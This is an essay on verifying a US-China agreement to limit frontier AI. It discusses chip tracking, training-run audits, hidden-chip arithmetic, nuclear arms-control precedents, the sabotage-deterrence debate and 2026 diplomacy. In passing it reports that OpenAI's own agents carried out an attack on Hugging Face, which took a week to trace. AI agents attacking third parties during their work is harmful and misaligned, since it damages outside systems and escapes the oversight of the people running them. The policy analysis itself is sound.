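**Chips.** A few companies make nearly all advanced chips, so inspectors could count new ones as they left the factory. Chips already in use are harder to trace. The Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Those licences would give inspectors an initial list of buyers, but chips also reach buyers who should not have them. In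 October, a Chinese university with close military ties bought advanced Nvidia chips despite being on an American blacklist. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software to estimate a chip's location, but an owner who wanted to hide a chip could choose not to install it.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check how chips have been used in training runs. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the weights it is working on, and the developer keeps the code and data. Inspectors then repeat randomly chosen parts of the run. If the developer has lied, their results will not match the saved weights.

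Inspectors can check for a forbidden run without examining every chip. If the run uses 1% of the chips at a site, a random sample of 300 chips has about a 95% chance of including at least one that the run uses, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.95. The result is almost the same for a site with 10,000 chips and one with a million.

The method works only if the owner can't falsify the chips' records. Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND therefore propose six largely independent checks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices, and three on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. If each check independently missed half of all violations, only one in 64 would escape all six. But a government that controls the site and can threaten its staff might defeat several checks at once. Baker and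 colleagues add that some of the technology has yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

The purpose of a computing run is the hardest thing to determine. Many proposals rely on the difference between training a model, which needs very fast connections between thousands of chips, and running one for customers, which does not. Reinforcement learning has made this difference less useful, because much of the work consists of running the model to produce attempts at a task. AI agents doing research also look much like AI agents doing anything else.

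A cap on compute is therefore easier to verify than Amodei's waiting period. To check the waiting period, a Chinese inspector would have to know which model an American laboratory was using for which research, and would learn the laboratory's methods from the same logs. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, hopes that new tools will make checks credible without exposing such secrets. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, goes further, arguing that such tools could let both countries pace automated AI development without trusting each other. That may be right, but tools for checking chips and data centres are much closer to ready than tools for checking research.

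### How large a hidden programme could escape?

The size of a hidden programme determines what it could achieve. The table below shows how long undeclared Nvidia H100 chips would need to reach the cap in the draft treaty on superintelligence (10²⁴ operations), the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill (10²⁵), and Epoch AI's estimate of the operations used to train Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶), a frontier model that xAI released in July 2025. The times assume the chip speed implied by the draft treaty. Real training runs would probably take two or three times as long, because chips rarely work at full speed.

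| Hidden chips | Electricity needed | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 MW | 16 weeks | 3 years | 150 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 11 days | 16 weeks | 15 years |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 1 day | 11 days | 18 months |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 3 hours | 1 day | 8 weeks |

A site with 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and satellites would probably find it. A site with 10,000 chips uses about as much as a large factory, so a government could hide it inside one. Current estimates of China's chips are too uncertain to rule this out. The gap between Epoch's low and high estimates for smuggled chips alone is more than 100 times the number of chips at such a site.

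Smuggled chips may matter less in future. The Institute for Progress had forecast that smuggling would supply 7% of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027 and rented data centres abroad nearly a third, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Rented chips would be easier to inspect, because the host country could admit inspectors without China's permission.

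With 10,000 hidden chips, a country could break the draft treaty's cap in a day but would need at least 18 months to match a frontier run from 2025. For now, inspections could therefore probably prevent a country from secretly reaching the frontier, though they would miss smaller violations. Better algorithms will shorten the time needed. If the operations required for a given capability keep falling threefold each year, those 18 months will shrink to two months within two years. A hidden team that began with stolen weights could save even more time.

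### What arms control suggests

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan to control atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, starting with the uranium mines, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed instead to ban the bomb first and set up controls afterwards. Neither side would move first, and the plan failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

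The same dispute over who moves first could arise with AI. The United States would give up part of its lead as soon as both countries stopped, while China would have to open secret sites to foreigners. The draft treaty avoids one Soviet objection by giving both countries a veto, but a violator could then block action against itself.

The comparison with 1946 is too pessimistic in one respect, because the rivals' interests overlap more now. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, and the Soviet Union badly wanted it. Today, neither the United States nor China would benefit from a superintelligence that nobody could control. The comparison is too optimistic in another respect, because frontier AI already earns companies tens of billions of dollars, while nuclear technology earned them almost nothing in 1946.

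The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a more encouraging case. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors counted the missiles at the start, watched their destruction and made visits at short notice. They also kept a continuous watch outside one factory in each country for 13 years. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the Americans X-rayed outgoing railway cars to check which missile was inside without opening its container.

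Inspectors could watch chip factories in much the same way. But the scanner worked because the permitted and banned missiles differed physically, while the same chip can train a permitted model or a banned one.

A hidden missile would also have mattered less than a hidden superintelligence. Both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so neither could have won a war by cheating on one type, and both had time to deal with violations. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the treaty and withdrew five years later. A country that took that long to respond to a secret AI project would almost certainly be too late.

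### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of restraint that could work without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Their argument has four steps:

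1. A state that built superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and if it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Its rivals lose in both cases.
2. Rivals can learn about such a project, because it needs huge data centres and many staff, and AI companies have weak defences against state spies.
3. Sabotaging the project is much easier than building it.
4. A state that expects sabotage will therefore not make a bid for dominance.

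Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading AI powers are already in this position. A rival could begin with espionage and covert sabotage and, if those failed, move on to open cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. To make the situation more stable, they want governments to explain in advance how they would respond, build large data centres far from cities, and allow some mutual inspection. They oppose a crash programme by the American government to build superintelligence because they think it would provoke such attacks.

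The first step is plausible for anyone who thinks superintelligence would be decisive. But the fourth doesn't follow as easily as in the nuclear case. A country that starts a nuclear war may lose its cities, whereas a country whose AI project is sabotaged loses a project and can try again. Suppose success would bring a gain *G*, failure would cost *L*, and the project has a chance *p* of surviving sabotage. The bid is worthwhile if

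*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*.

If a state would gain ten times as much from a successful project as it would lose from a sabotaged one, it should go ahead whenever the project has more than about a 9% chance of surviving. The threat of sabotage therefore deters a state only if the sabotage would be very reliable or very damaging to it. Unreliable sabotage could still delay a project.

#### Unclear red lines

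A threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that MAIM lacks a clear line that rivals could recognise in time to act. AI improves gradually, and ordinary commercial research can turn into a bid for dominance without any obvious change.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to their critics that the full automation of AI research could serve as the line, that talks could make it clearer, and that deterrence has often worked when the exact line was uncertain. The last point is fair. For example, the United States has been deliberately vague for decades about whether it would defend Taiwan.

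Anthropic's experience in 2026 still favours Abecassis, since even people with access to the company's internal data disagreed about whether its models had crossed its acceleration threshold. A foreign intelligence service would know much less and would have to choose between acting early on weak evidence and waiting until it might be too late. Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at activities that rivals can observe. This is sensible, but it would make the arrangement much more like a treaty limiting chips and training runs.

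#### Hidden and dispersed projects

In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states could see one another's projects well enough or be confident that sabotage would work. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND likewise point out in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that a state could spread its work over many sites, so copies of the weights would survive the loss of any one data centre.

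Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a project large enough to win would be hard to hide, because it would need vast amounts of computing power and many people, any of whom might talk or have their messages intercepted. The figures above for hidden chips support this for now, since a programme small enough to hide would take far longer than an open one, but the argument will weaken as algorithms improve.

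Deterrence also depends on poor security. Stricter protection like Anthropic's makes it harder for criminals and foreign states to steal a model, but also for a rival to see that nobody has crossed the line. If governments want both secure laboratories and stable deterrence, they will have to deliberately share some information with each other.

#### Escalation between nuclear powers

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also warn that sabotage could lead to war. Under mutual assured destruction, a country threatens to retaliate, whereas a country that threatens sabotage is threatening to strike first, against a rival that has attacked nobody. The rival might treat an attack on its data centres as an attack on the nation, particularly if its armed forces also used them.

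Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states would have reason to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence whether or not anyone called this a strategy, so governments should make their responses predictable. States could also begin with limited and reversible measures. Their reply is a good argument for discussing the danger openly, but it doesn't show that the threat is credible. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, when China had no bomb to retaliate with. They decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. A president would probably be even more reluctant to attack a country that has hundreds of nuclear weapons.

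States could also retaliate for sabotage that never happened. OpenAI needed a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. If the victim had been a Chinese laboratory, Beijing might have spent that week believing the American government was responsible. A government that expected sabotage would be more likely to make this mistake.

Deterrence therefore needs much the same information as an agreement, including where the chips are, what large runs are doing and who caused an incident. Without this information, a threat may fail to stop a real bid or may cause an attack on an innocent project. Deterrence is more promising as a way to enforce an agreement than as a replacement for one, because two countries that had this information could agree on limits and reserve the threat for serious cheating found by inspectors.

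### American and Chinese talks in 2026

The United States and China first agreed to talk. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced a government dialogue on AI after Trump visited Beijing in May. The White House had not yet formally announced it. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the first such talks under the Trump administration would be held before Xi's visit to Washington.

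*U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that by 21 September the two countries were discussing a system for warning each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. At the summit that week they agreed to set up an incident channel and hold another exchange on risks and benefits. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's version of the agreement, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's. The two versions are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where China wrote "AI". Trump said Xi liked the new term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

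Trump also ruled out much of what a verified agreement would require. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open its AI to China, because the United States was at least a year ahead. Independent estimates put the lead at seven to nine months. In the models of the race, a clear leader has the most room to be careful, but Trump used the American lead as an argument against caution.

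US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail in November. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue would let both sides exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, but it included no commitment to slow development. Bessent wanted either side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

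#### The "joint guardrails"

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. There Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day in Washington, Trump said that superintelligence might be "too super" and that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". He did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported.

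The two statements are compatible, because a president can reject worldwide rules and still want an arrangement with one rival. But they make it unlikely that Trump had a treaty with international inspectors in mind.

On the same day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither this understanding nor any guardrails.

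| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | A dialogue on "Super Intelligence", with the next exchange by November | A dialogue on AI, with the next exchange in November |
| Incident channel | Both sides agreed to create it | Both sides agreed to create it |
| Safety limits | The presidents agreed on "joint guardrails" | Xi called for more communication and coordination on safety risks |
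| Military AI | The presidents agreed that people should always be involved | Xi said AI should always remain under human control, without mentioning weapons |

The incident channel is the firmest result, because both governments described it the same way. The evidence for the guardrails is mainly Trump's own statement, which Chinese state media reported as his remark rather than as an agreed result. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the Chinese economist Cui Fan suggested that Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Baruch's plan met similar suspicion in 1946.

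The military understanding is also vague. It could require a commander to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work. There is a precedent in the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

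#### What binds either side

None of these announcements legally obliges either country to limit a model, admit an inspector or slow down. Neither government appears to have published the text of any guardrails by early December. Either could abandon the incident channel or fail to answer it without breaking a treaty. China declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, when talking would have been especially useful.

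Trade gives the United States and China a reason to keep talking. In November the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry said this violated understandings between the two presidents. But The Straits Times reported that China also extended its suspension of export curbs on several important minerals, which suggests it wanted to keep the trade truce. A shared interest in trade could help AI talks survive a dispute, although a serious trade conflict could just as easily end them.

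China has not set out a clear agenda of its own for the dialogue, according to a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing. This leaves the United States to shape much of it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida. They could make the incident channel more useful without solving verification, but they would have to define a serious incident, name the officials who must answer, and set a deadline for the first warning.

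Two rival states could also promise each other notice of very large training runs. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed in 1988 to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. Giving notice would not slow either state down, and either could still hide a run. But each could use satellites to check whether the other's largest data centres matched its declarations, and a few years of accurate declarations would give each some evidence about whether the other could keep a stricter agreement.
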